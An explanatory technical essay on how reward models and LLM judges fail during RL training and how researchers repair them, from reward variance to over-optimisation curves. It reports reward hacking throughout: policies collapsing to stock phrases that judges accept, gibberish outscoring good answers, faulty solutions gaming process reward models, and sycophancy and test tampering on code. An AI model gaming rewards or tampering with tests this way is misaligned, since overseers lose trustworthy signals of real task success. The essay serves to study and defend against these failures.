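A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still train a policy poorly. Suppose it scores four answers about ibuprofen 0.503, 0.501, 0.499 and 0.497, in the right order. Their advantages are only a few thousandths, so each update barely changes the policy.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analysed this effect. They define reward variance as the spread of the scores over the answers that the policy is likely to write:

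$$\mathrm{Var} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score for the question. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$, averaged over the training questions. If the variance is a thousand times lower, this minimum time is ten times longer. The result holds however accurate the reward model is.

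If the scores were just small, multiplying them all by 10 would solve the problem. Razin and colleagues rule out this case in their experiments by putting all the reward models on the same scale. The harder case is a reward model that gives nearly the same score to all the likely answers but separates unusual ones widely. Razin and colleagues say that their conclusions also apply to GRPO, although one would expect it to be less affected because it divides by the spread of each group's scores.

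For their main experiment, they used a strong reward model as the true reward and trained five weaker ones on its preferences. The five differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy's own answers rather than from a public dataset of other models' answers. They also made an artificial reward model that kept the true reward's rankings but squeezed the scores together.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
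|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect rankings, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The artificial reward model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first couple of passes through the data, a less accurate reward model even worked better than the true reward. Over the first pass, the increase in true reward correlated strongly with reward variance (0.83) and slightly negatively with accuracy on the policy's answers (−0.28). An average of variance and accuracy predicted the increase best (0.94). These correlations cover only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so they are not good evidence that accuracy does harm. With longer training, the gains from the less accurate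 reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

Slow teaching is the less serious fault, because it wastes computation but doesn't push the policy in the wrong direction. The last two columns of the table show a more worrying result. Of the five trained reward models, the one that had never seen the policy's answers did best on other models' answers, which public benchmarks use, and worst on the policy's own. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern taught poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

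The best reward model also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9, and found that different policies did best with different reward models. The model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for every policy, so the policies earned steadily more of its reward, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest true improvement. A developer can check both accuracy and variance with little effort by drawing several answers per question from the policy about to be trained, having trusted raters compare them, and measuring how often the reward model agrees with the raters and how widely its scores vary.

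### Changing the wording

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) altered questions and answers in ten ways that might occur in normal use, and measured the effect on 26 reward models. Five changes were to the question, such as typing errors or a stray web link at the end. The other five were to the answers, which the tests described so far leave unchanged, and included synonyms, translation into another language and added formatting.

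A change can weaken a reward model's preference for the correct choice without reversing it, so Zang and colleagues measured confidence, which is the Bradley–Terry probability of the correct choice. For each comparison, they subtracted the confidence after the change from the confidence before it. The effect size is the average of these differences divided by their standard deviation. If a change had no systematic effect, rises and drops would be equally likely, so to test whether a drop could be due to chance, they randomly flipped the signs of the differences many times and counted how often the result was at least as bad.

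On everyday chat questions, 22 of the 26 reward models lost a statistically significant amount of confidence under at least one type of change. All 22 did so when the answers were translated, and 20 did when synonyms replaced key words. The Skywork model that led RewardBench 2 in 2025 was one of the 22, with effect sizes of 0.55 for translation, 0.45 for synonyms and 0.27 for typing errors. The reward models' confidence was much more stable on maths and code than on chat and safety. Some of the drops may be reasonable, since automatic translation and synonym replacement can change what an answer means.

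Zang and colleagues then trained policies with ten of these reward models, five that had done well in the audit and five that had done badly. They used each reward model to train one policy under normal conditions and another with the changes mixed in, and GPT-5 compared the two. The worse a reward model had done in the audit, the more often its second policy lost (a rank correlation of −0.88). Choosing reward models from the two extremes probably strengthened the correlation. The comparison also measures how much messy inputs harm training, not how good the policies trained under normal conditions were.

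### Judges that accept empty answers

Some failures are simple enough to find without searching for them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found one when a training run collapsed. A language model was judging whether the policy's answers matched a reference answer. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, with only a stock phrase for introducing a solution and no solution after it, but the judge kept marking them correct.

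The researchers then gave a range of judges ten near-empty responses, some just a punctuation mark, to questions from five datasets. They also measured how well the judges agreed with people on ordinary answers, using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Near-empty responses accepted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
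| Qwen2.5, 72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |

OpenAI's o1 accepted 6.0% of empty answers on average and 37.3% in the worst case, meaning the highest rate for any one response on any one dataset. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 12.4% and 57.7%. A judge's agreement with people did little to predict these failures. The large Qwen judge matched human verdicts better than the small one did, but accepted five times as many empty answers. Results across the Qwen family did not vary steadily with size. The smallest judge accepted the fewest empty answers but was almost useless for judging ordinary ones, and judges with 7 to 14 billion parameters offered the best balance.

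Written reasoning was not a reliable defence. When the judges reasoned first and took a majority vote over five attempts, the rate for the large Qwen judge fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but the rate for the small one rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. On grade-school maths, the share the small judge accepted rose from 12.8% to 87.6%.

One possible explanation is that the judge solves the problem itself, finds that its own solution matches the reference and credits the empty response. Reasoning would then make the problem worse by giving the judge room to work out the solution. This explanation also fits what happened when Zhao and colleagues left the question out of the prompt, so that the judge saw only the response and the reference. The large judge then accepted no empty answers on grade-school maths. But the judge needs the question for many other tasks, where several differently worded answers may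 be right.

These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. The test is still worth running on any judge, because it takes only a few hundred verdicts and any failure is obvious.

### Gibberish that outscores good answers

Answers that reward models overrate usually have something in their favour, such as length or a confident tone. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models also overrate text that any reader can see is meaningless. They used reinforcement learning to search for such text, modifying the set-up so that the search was not limited to readable language. The search learned only from the reward model's scores, without access to the model's internals.

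Their main target was the Skywork model that led RewardBench 2, which is built on Llama. They also attacked a sibling built on Qwen. The test used 100 prompts, with eight gibberish responses to each from two versions of the search:

| Text | Average score, Llama-based | Beat GPT-5's answer | Average score, Qwen-based | Beat GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – | 8.1 | – |
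| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% | −7.9 | 1.0% |
| Gibberish, first search | 33.6 | 97.6% | 16.9 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish, second search | 43.8 | 100% | 14.8 | 92.9% |

The low scores for random tokens show that the reward models score most nonsense low, so a test on randomly chosen nonsense would have found nothing wrong. Before the second search began to learn, its output averaged −18.2 on the Llama-based model and beat GPT-5's answer about 1% of the time. As in the ibuprofen example, the errors are rare, but optimisation still found them.

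Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 16-point gap in scores means odds of about 9 million to 1 that a rater would prefer the gibberish. A wide gap therefore doesn't show that the inputs resemble the reward model's training data.

Zhang and colleagues had switched off the KL penalty. With the penalty on, a policy in ordinary training is unlikely to learn to write such text. Suppose the original policy gives each token of a 2,048-token piece of gibberish a probability of 1 in 1,000. A policy that always wrote this text would have a KL divergence of about 14,100 nats from the original. At $\beta = 0.05$, the value that Malik and colleagues used, the penalty would be about 700 points, while the reward would rise by only 26. The actual penalty would be smaller, because the gibberish is repetitive and language models predict repetition well, but it would probably still exceed the gain.

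A person who submits text to an automatic scorer faces no such penalty. On a health website, readers would notice gibberish at once. The danger is greater where nobody reads the highest-scoring texts, such as when a reward model filters millions of documents for a training set.

### Process reward models under growing pressure

*Reward Under Attack* applied three levels of pressure to process reward models for maths, two from Skywork (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and one from Qwen (7 billion). The Skywork models estimate the chance of success after each step, so the study used the last step's score for the whole solution. The Qwen model looks for the first mistake, so the study used the lowest step score.

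The first level changed the question or the solution without any search. These are the average changes in score for the two larger models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Change | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| An invented assumption in the reasoning | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| An unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |

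Rewording had little effect on either model's scores, as it should. Substituting an unrelated question should have brought nearly every score down to zero, because the solution no longer answered the question, but the average drops were small. The paper's text describes Skywork as reliable at detecting unrelated questions, which doesn't fit its average change of −0.20.

At the second level, the researchers used the models' internal calculations to search for short sequences of tokens that raise the score of a flawed solution. With 100 added tokens, the smaller Skywork model's average score on eight flawed solutions rose from 0.24 to 0.95. The same tokens also raised its average score on eight solutions to problems from another year, from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork model was much less vulnerable, with a rise of at most 0.07 on the new problems.

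The attack seemed to fail completely on the Qwen model, whose scores on the new problems fell slightly. The researchers suggest that scoring a solution by its worst step protects the model, because tokens that raise one step's score may lower another's. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. They had to put the tokens in a different place for this model, and even on the search's own practice problems, the tokens it found lowered the score from 0.66 to 0.44. The search therefore failed to find an attack, which doesn't show that none exists.

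For the third level, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from the AIME, a hard maths competition, with a process reward model's score as the only reward. With the smaller Skywork model, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never passed 4% because the policy had learned to write elaborate but faulty solutions. With the Qwen model, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy gave the same reply to every problem, a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step.

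The model that had resisted the token search failed worst in training, and its scoring rule probably explains both results. When a solution is scored by its worst step, a policy can get the maximum score by writing one harmless step and stopping. *Stop Summation* used this rule to discourage padding, but the rule can also reward a policy for leaving out the solution, unless something else in the reward requires an answer.

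To find out what the Skywork model had been rewarding, the researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score on new problems fell from 0.64 to 0.47, compared with 0.25 for the untrained policy. They attribute this drop, which is 43% of the gain from training, to style. The other 57% remained after rewording, but it can't reflect much real progress either, because hardly any of the answers were right.

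AIME problems are extremely hard for such a small policy, so it had little chance of earning its reward by solving them. A stronger policy might have improved at maths for a while before it found the same shortcuts. A short trial run before a long one would still be wise, because only a trial run tests a reward signal together with the policy that will train against it. A developer with a limited budget for expert reviews could spend part of it on the highest-scoring answers from the trial, since overrated answers are concentrated there.

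### Beating superhuman Go programs

In Go, the rules settle who has won, so the final reward contains no error. A value function that learns from it can still be badly wrong. The Go program KataGo combines a network, which estimates who will win from a given position, with a search that looks ahead through possible moves. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents to beat KataGo, and these opponents won more than 97% of their games against it when it ran at superhuman settings.

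The adversarial programs won by tricking KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. Human experts could learn the method and use it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, which suggests that the weakness isn't specific to one network.

Search, a form of deliberation, makes a Go program far stronger against ordinary opponents, but it relies on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the network misjudges a whole family of positions, looking a few moves further mostly leads to more positions it misjudges. Reasoning judges have a similar weakness when the model that writes the reasoning shares the error the reasoning is supposed to catch.

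KataGo learned mainly from games against itself. A critic's errors shrink as it sees real results, but only for situations that come up, and a strong player has little reason to steer towards the strange positions that these opponents create. Wang and colleagues also attacked versions of KataGo that had trained on such games as a defence, and found that the core weakness remained.

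## Making the signal harder to exploit

KataGo stayed beatable even after training on the kind of games it had lost. A repaired reward model may fail in the same way, so the most informative test is to search the repaired model for exploits again. Researchers more often test a repair on the exploits it was built to stop. A developer can repair the training data, the reward model, or the way its scores update the policy.

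### Adding exploits to the training data

Random nonsense makes poor training data because reward models already score it low. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, instead train a policy to find answers that fool one reward model but not another. Their method, Adv-RM, puts both models' scores on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The attacking policy then earns

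$$r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y),$$

where $r_1$ is the reward model under attack and $r_2$ is the other one. It earns this only if $r_1$ scores the answer above the original policy's average for that question. With $\lambda = 10$, an answer that scores 0.5 on the first model and −3 on the second earns 30.5, while one that scores 3 and 1 earns −7. The search therefore favours answers that the second model considers terrible and the first considers slightly better than usual.

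Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. In 100%, 83% and 79% of cases respectively, the attack produced an answer that scored higher but that human judges considered worse. The smallest model overrated answers that just repeated the question, the middle one accepted gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the largest gave high scores to answers without punctuation.

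For the repair, they used reward models with 8 billion parameters. They paired each exploit with an ordinary answer labelled as better, added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data and trained a new reward model from scratch. Then they attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. Attacking the retrained model is the right kind of test, but the attacker used the same search method each time, and a different one might still succeed.

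Policies could train against the repaired reward models for two to three times as many steps before their quality declined. In a version of the experiment with a gold reward model, the policies' peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was a wider safety margin. The full procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Adding far more than 1,000 exploits made the results worse, perhaps because the exploits were too alike.

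Adv-RM needs no human labels because it relies on the second reward model to recognise bad answers. Its search therefore does not target answers that both models overrate. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) presents REFORM, a method that needs no second reward model. REFORM starts with a policy trained to write good answers. At each step, it takes the policy's most likely next words and picks one that the reward model scores low, with an adjustment to keep the text readable. The result should be a good answer with an undeservedly low score. To find bad answers with high scores, REFORM picks high-scoring words from a policy trained on reversed preferences. In one example, the reward model gave −1.2 to a misspelled, oddly capitalised refusal to help with a cyberattack and 2.1 to an answer that explained how to carry one out.

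Pathmanathan and Huang applied the search to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model found easiest. They kept the new answers that reversed the model's ranking, added them to the training data with the correct labels and retrained the model from scratch. They then tested it with four fixed changes to the text: adding padding, or capitalising, repeating or misspelling harmful words. Robustness, measured by how much these changes reduced accuracy, improved by 35% to 45% on average, though it declined slightly for capitalisation. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell by 0.6 percentage points on one dataset and 1.7 on the other. When they instead continued training the old model on the new answers alone, accuracy dropped to 51.5%, close to chance.

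The same four changes were used before and after the repair. The results show that the reward model became less sensitive to clumsy writing, but they don't show whether a second run of REFORM would find new failures as easily as the first.

A developer can also train for consistency without searching for exploits. In *reWordBench* (2025), Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues trained a reward model to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same text. On a set of difficult chat questions, this roughly halved the accuracy the model lost when the text was altered, and it also helped with alterations other than paraphrases. It did not help on safety questions, which the training data may not have covered.

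### Averaging several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models, usually trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. Its members may make different mistakes, and a developer can use their disagreement as a warning. Suppose three reward models score three answers to the ibuprofen question:

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
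| Careful and correct | 6, 5, 4 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 4 |
| Cites an invented guideline | 8, 7, 1 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 1 |
| Confident, omits the kidneys | 8, 8, 7 | 7.7 | 7.2 | 7 |

The mean of the three models' scores ranks the answer with the invented guideline above the careful answer, because two of the models overrate it. The two cautious rules reverse that order. But all three models overrate the confident answer, perhaps because the raters liked confident answers, so it ranks first under every rule.

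Averaging only removes errors that differ between models. If each model's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two models' errors have correlation $\rho$, the error of the average over $n$ models has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging three models reduces the error variance by a third, and averaging a hundred reduces it by slightly less than half. Models trained on the same comparisons are likely to have strongly correlated errors.

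*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) describes early research on ensembles. Thomas Coste and colleagues found that cautious ensembles reduced reward hacking, but Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that policies still exploited features that every member overrated. A policy trained against an ensemble is a mild form of informed attacker because it earns reward only for answers that raise the combined score, so the errors left for it to find are the ones the members share.

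Penalizing answers on which reward models disagree can also penalize good answers. A correct answer about a rare drug might score 8, 7 and 1 because the drug was missing from one model's training data. Bukharin and colleagues measured how well disagreement between two reward models predicted a gold reward model's score. The correlation was almost zero (−0.05) on ordinary answers and −0.70 on answers from their attacking policy. A penalty for disagreement may therefore add mostly noise until the policy starts to write strange answers.

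### Keeping scores centred

A reward model can lower the Bradley–Terry loss just by enlarging the numbers fed into its scoring head, without judging the answers any better. Hong and colleagues found that the overall size of these numbers came to vary too much between answers, and they identify this as the main reason reward models do badly on unfamiliar text. They reduce the variation by penalising scores that are not centred on zero.

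Hong and colleagues tested the method on familiar and new questions, with answers from familiar and new language models, and it beat the alternatives in all four combinations. With better data and a model of 8 billion parameters, accuracy on RM-Bench was more than 5% higher than with the plain loss. They also report that a policy trained with the new reward model wrote answers 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The shorter answers are encouraging because padding is a common way to exploit a reward model.

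The penalty doesn't help everywhere. *BaseReward* (2025), which describes a reward model for images and text, tested a similar penalty at several strengths and left it out of the final recipe. The four tests by Hong and colleagues also used ordinary answers from other models, so they provide little evidence about a deliberate search for answers the reward model overrates. Such a search could still succeed, but if the scores were less extreme, training would push a policy toward those answers less strongly.

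### Editing the scoring head

Retraining a reward model for every new exploit takes time. Liu, Bo and colleagues (*HARVE*, 2026) instead change the weights of the scoring head directly. To find out what to change, they built a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a flawed one of similar length and structure. The flaws include invented authority, broken reasoning, missing caveats and polished writing that hides mistakes. For the 784 pairs about law, policy or regulatory compliance, two lawyers wrote or revised the good answers, GPT-5-mini added the flaws, and law students checked the results. The other 419 pairs came from an existing benchmark.

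Eight public reward models scored the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of the 967 pairs set aside for testing. They were much less accurate on some types of flaw. When the flawed answer left out the caveats, one model scored the good answer higher only 21% of the time. In our example, such an answer would say ibuprofen is safe without mentioning the exception for people with kidney disease.

HARVE takes the pairs with a given flaw that fooled the reward model. For each pair, it subtracts the numbers that reach the scoring head for the good answer from those for the flawed one. The average difference gives a direction associated with that flaw. HARVE repeats this for the three or four professional flaws that the model handles worst, and then reduces the scoring head's weights along those directions:

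$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w.$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights, $Pw$ is the part of $w$ that lies along the directions, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit.

Suppose the scoring head receives only two numbers, one for medical content and one for confidence, and gives each a weight of 1. A good answer with values of 3 and 1 scores 4, and an overconfident one with values of 2 and 3 scores 5. The overconfident answer differs from the good one by −1 in content and +2 in confidence. With $\alpha = 1$, the weights become 1.2 and 0.6, and both answers score 4.2. With $\alpha = 1.25$, the weights become 1.25 and 0.5, and the good answer scores 4.25 while the overconfident one scores 4.0.

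At $\alpha = 1$, the average score gap for the pairs that fooled the model is always exactly zero. That probably explains why the best setting was above 1 for all eight reward models, ranging from 1.1 to 2.5. At those strengths, the edited model penalises the exploited pattern instead of ignoring it, which could unfairly lower the score of a good answer that shares it.

On the targeted flaws, the edit raised the share of correct choices by an average of 21.1 percentage points according to the paper's text, or about 24 according to its results table. Additional training on the same examples helped much less. On the other flaws, five models improved and three lost between 0.4 and 1.9 points. Seven of the eight models improved on the hard part of RM-Bench, but Liu and colleagues considered RM-Bench scores when choosing $\alpha$, so this isn't fully independent evidence.

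The HARVE paper does not use the edited models to train a policy, so it does not show how they hold up under optimisation. A scoring head typically has thousands of weights, and HARVE corrects at most four directions. An attacker who knew which four could look for exploits in the other directions.

### An auditor that reads internal states

A reward model may give a good answer and an exploit the same score for different reasons, and its internal activations may show the difference. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a small network, the auditor, to read these activations and estimate the probability that a high score is deserved. Alongside it, they train an attacking policy that gains reward for high scores and loses reward when the auditor's estimate is low. Each adapts to the other, and the auditor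 also continues to train on old exploits it had missed.

They then freeze the auditor and use it to train an ordinary policy. The reward becomes

$$r(x,y) \cdot A(x,y)^{\gamma},$$

where $A$ is the auditor's probability and $\gamma$ is 2 or 3. If two answers both score 0.9 and the auditor gives them probabilities of 0.89 and 0.21, their rewards with $\gamma = 2$ are 0.71 and 0.04. The formula only works for positive scores, because multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it.

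The auditor's two probabilities are averages over 500 good answers and 500 exploits with similarly high scores. GPT-4, which was given only the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34. The activations therefore contained information about the exploits that was missing from the final score.

Beigi and colleagues compared several repairs on the same policies. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and cheating means tampering with the tests or writing code that only fits them:

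| Repair | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Cheating on code | Code that really works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Ensemble (mean) | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Retraining on the attacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The other repairs made the policy less sycophantic but also less helpful, while the auditor barely reduced helpfulness. The policy's sycophancy before reinforcement learning was 34.1%, so the auditor prevented nearly all of the increase. It was less effective against cheating, which had started at 3.8%. Adv-RM probably did worse than the auditor because its two reward models had learned the same bias towards agreeable answers, so their scores for those answers did not diverge.

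The method in the fourth row trains the reward model on the same attacker's answers that the auditor uses. The comparison suggests that checking each answer during training has a benefit beyond that of good examples of exploits.

The auditor faced an attacker that knew about it, but only during the auditor's training. Once the auditor is frozen, its mistakes become part of the reward, and a policy can learn to exploit them. Beigi and colleagues argue that ordinary training puts less pressure on the auditor than an attacker trained to evade it. That is plausible for a run like theirs, but testing the finished auditor against a new attack would give better evidence. An auditor can also miss kinds of exploit that were not in its training. An auditor trained on sycophancy cut the average answer from 347 to 178 tokens in a test of padding, but reduced cheating on code only from 61% to 48%.

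### Discounting updates that a small error could reverse

An error in the reward model does the most damage when it reverses the sign of an answer's advantage, because training then pushes the policy the wrong way. Ono and colleagues calculate how small a change to the scoring head's weights would be enough:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}.$$

Here $A_j$ is the advantage of answer $j$, $h_j$ is the list of numbers passed to the scoring head, and $\bar h$ is the average of those lists over the group. A small error can flip the sign of the advantage if the advantage is small or if the reward model represents the answer very differently from the others. SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by $1 - \varepsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\varepsilon$ is the size of error to guard against.

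Suppose two answers each have an advantage of 0.6, but one is at a distance of 2 from the group average and the other at 12. Their values of $\Delta$ are 0.3 and 0.05. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the first advantage shrinks to 0.4 and the second becomes −0.6. SignCert-PO therefore discounts the first answer and trains the policy away from the second, even though the reward model gave it a positive advantage. The researchers set $\varepsilon$ so that between 10% and 50% of the advantages in each batch changed sign.

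They compared it with plain training, which used a version of GRPO, and with a cautious ensemble of three smaller reward models. The figures show how often a stronger judge preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer:

| Task and policy | Before training | Plain training | Cautious ensemble | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
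| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

The gain in the first row was very large, but plain training had reached 55.8% before it collapsed, compared with a peak of 62.1% for SignCert-PO, so a developer who stopped plain training at the right moment would have lost only about six points. On summaries with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, SignCert-PO gave no benefit, and a rival method that discourages unfamiliar answers reached 78.3%. The ensemble did worse than plain training on every summary task but better on both instruction tasks. Using larger reward models in the ensemble made no difference in the one case the researchers tried.

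SignCert-PO adds almost no computation and needs only one reward model, though it requires access to that model's internals. Ono and colleagues used the stronger judge to help choose the settings for every method, so the comparison is fair. A developer would also need some trusted judgements to choose these settings.

The formula guards against a worst-case error in the scoring head, but an attacker who can write any answer may also exploit errors in the earlier layers. If those layers misread an answer and the reward model overrates it by a wide margin, the answer can keep its advantage even after the discount. The researchers tested the method by training policies with it, but did not search separately for answers that it would still overrate.

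### Combining repairs

Repairs that act at different stages should work together, but few combinations have much evidence. Ono and colleagues combined SignCert-PO with a method that retrains the reward model on the policy's new answers. On the first task in the table, retraining alone gave 57.6%, SignCert-PO alone gave 60.0% and the two together gave 62.3%. The combined result comes from a single run, and SignCert-PO's results varied by about two points between runs, so the gain from combining them is uncertain.

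The evidence for keeping a KL penalty alongside SignCert-PO is stronger. With a very weak penalty, quality collapsed with or without SignCert-PO, while with two stronger penalties SignCert-PO did better than plain training with the same penalty. Beigi and colleagues also kept a KL penalty when they trained policies with the auditor.

Bukharin and colleagues suggest combining Adv-RM with an older method that trains reward models to reject answers taken from other questions. They compared the two methods but did not test the combination. The older method was competitive with Adv-RM, but training with it was less stable.

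Some combinations would need extra work. An auditor is trained on the activations of one particular reward model. Retraining that model on new exploits changes its activations, so the developer would have to train the auditor again. HARVE changes only the scoring head, so an existing auditor could still use the activations. But that auditor would have been trained on exploits of the old scores, so the developer should run the attacking policy again on the edited model before relying on both together.

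## Deciding how hard to optimise against the signal

Repairs make a reward model's errors rarer or smaller, but some remain, and a policy that trains for long enough tends to find them. Developers therefore have to decide how far training may move the policy to raise its score. They usually measure this movement with KL divergence.

### A price or a budget

The standard training objective subtracts a penalty from the reward model's average score, equal to $\beta$ for each nat of distance from the original policy. A developer can instead set a budget $K$ and maximise the score over all policies within $K$ nats of the original. Each $\beta$ leads to some distance, so in theory the two methods are nearly interchangeable, but $\beta$ can be hard to choose. In the earlier example of the rare ibuprofen answer with an invented guideline, halving $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 moves the best policy from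 0.5 to 6.4 nats away and makes the dangerous answer the usual one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* adjusted $\beta$ during training to keep the distance near a target, which guards against such jumps.

Suppose the scores of the original policy's answers to a question follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. The best policy at price $\beta$ then has an average score that is higher by $s^2/\beta$, and its KL divergence is $s^2/(2\beta^2)$. Together these give

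$$\text{gain in score} = s\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}}.$$

One nat of KL divergence can raise the reward by 1.4 standard deviations, and four nats can raise it by only twice as much. This is why researchers often plot results against the square root of the KL divergence.

The formula gives the gain in the reward model's score, not in quality. If the reward model's errors were independent normal noise with the same variance as the true reward, half of that gain would be a gain in quality, and quality would keep rising as long as the score did. Quality can fall only if the errors are worse on the answers that training favours.

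### Picking the best of N answers

Best-of-N selection applies pressure without any training. The policy writes $N$ answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the top one. To find how far this moves the output from the original policy, rank every answer the policy could write by score, and let $u$ be an answer's position between 0 and 1. A single answer is equally likely to land anywhere, while the best of $N$ lands at $u$ with density $Nu^{N-1}$. The KL divergence is therefore

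$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \ln\!\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\,du = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

For 16 answers this is 1.84 nats, for 1,000 it is 5.9 and for 60,000 about 10.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If the policy answers "yes" or "no" with equal odds and the reward model prefers "yes", even a million attempts cannot move the output distribution more than $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, from the policy. The formula is accurate when the policy is unlikely to write the same answer twice, which is normally the case when it writes whole paragraphs.

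### The over-optimisation curves of 2022

The best-known measurements of how quality changes as optimisation increases come from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward model and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

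One of their test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 answers to choose from, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 answers it picked one about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 it picked a pothole, which the gold model rated slightly above the sponge, at 0.55. Single questions are this erratic, but the averages over many questions follow smooth curves. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score is

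$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method, and this $\beta$ is not the penalty per nat. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ describes how fast the proxy's errors offset that rise.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d^* = \alpha/2\beta$ and its height is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives the peak's position, $\alpha/2\beta$, as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta - \beta\ln d$, so the peak is at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and its height is $\beta d^*$.

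Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-N. The gain peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 answers. Sixteen answers already give a gain of 0.99. With 60,000 answers the gain is still 1.16, and losing all of it would take about 200 billion. Best-of-N is fairly safe here because its distance grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers.

Reinforcement learning doesn't slow down in this way. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. On their curve, the gain in quality falls back to zero when $d$ reaches $e$ times its value at the peak. If quality peaks at step 1,000, it will return to its starting level by about step 2,700.

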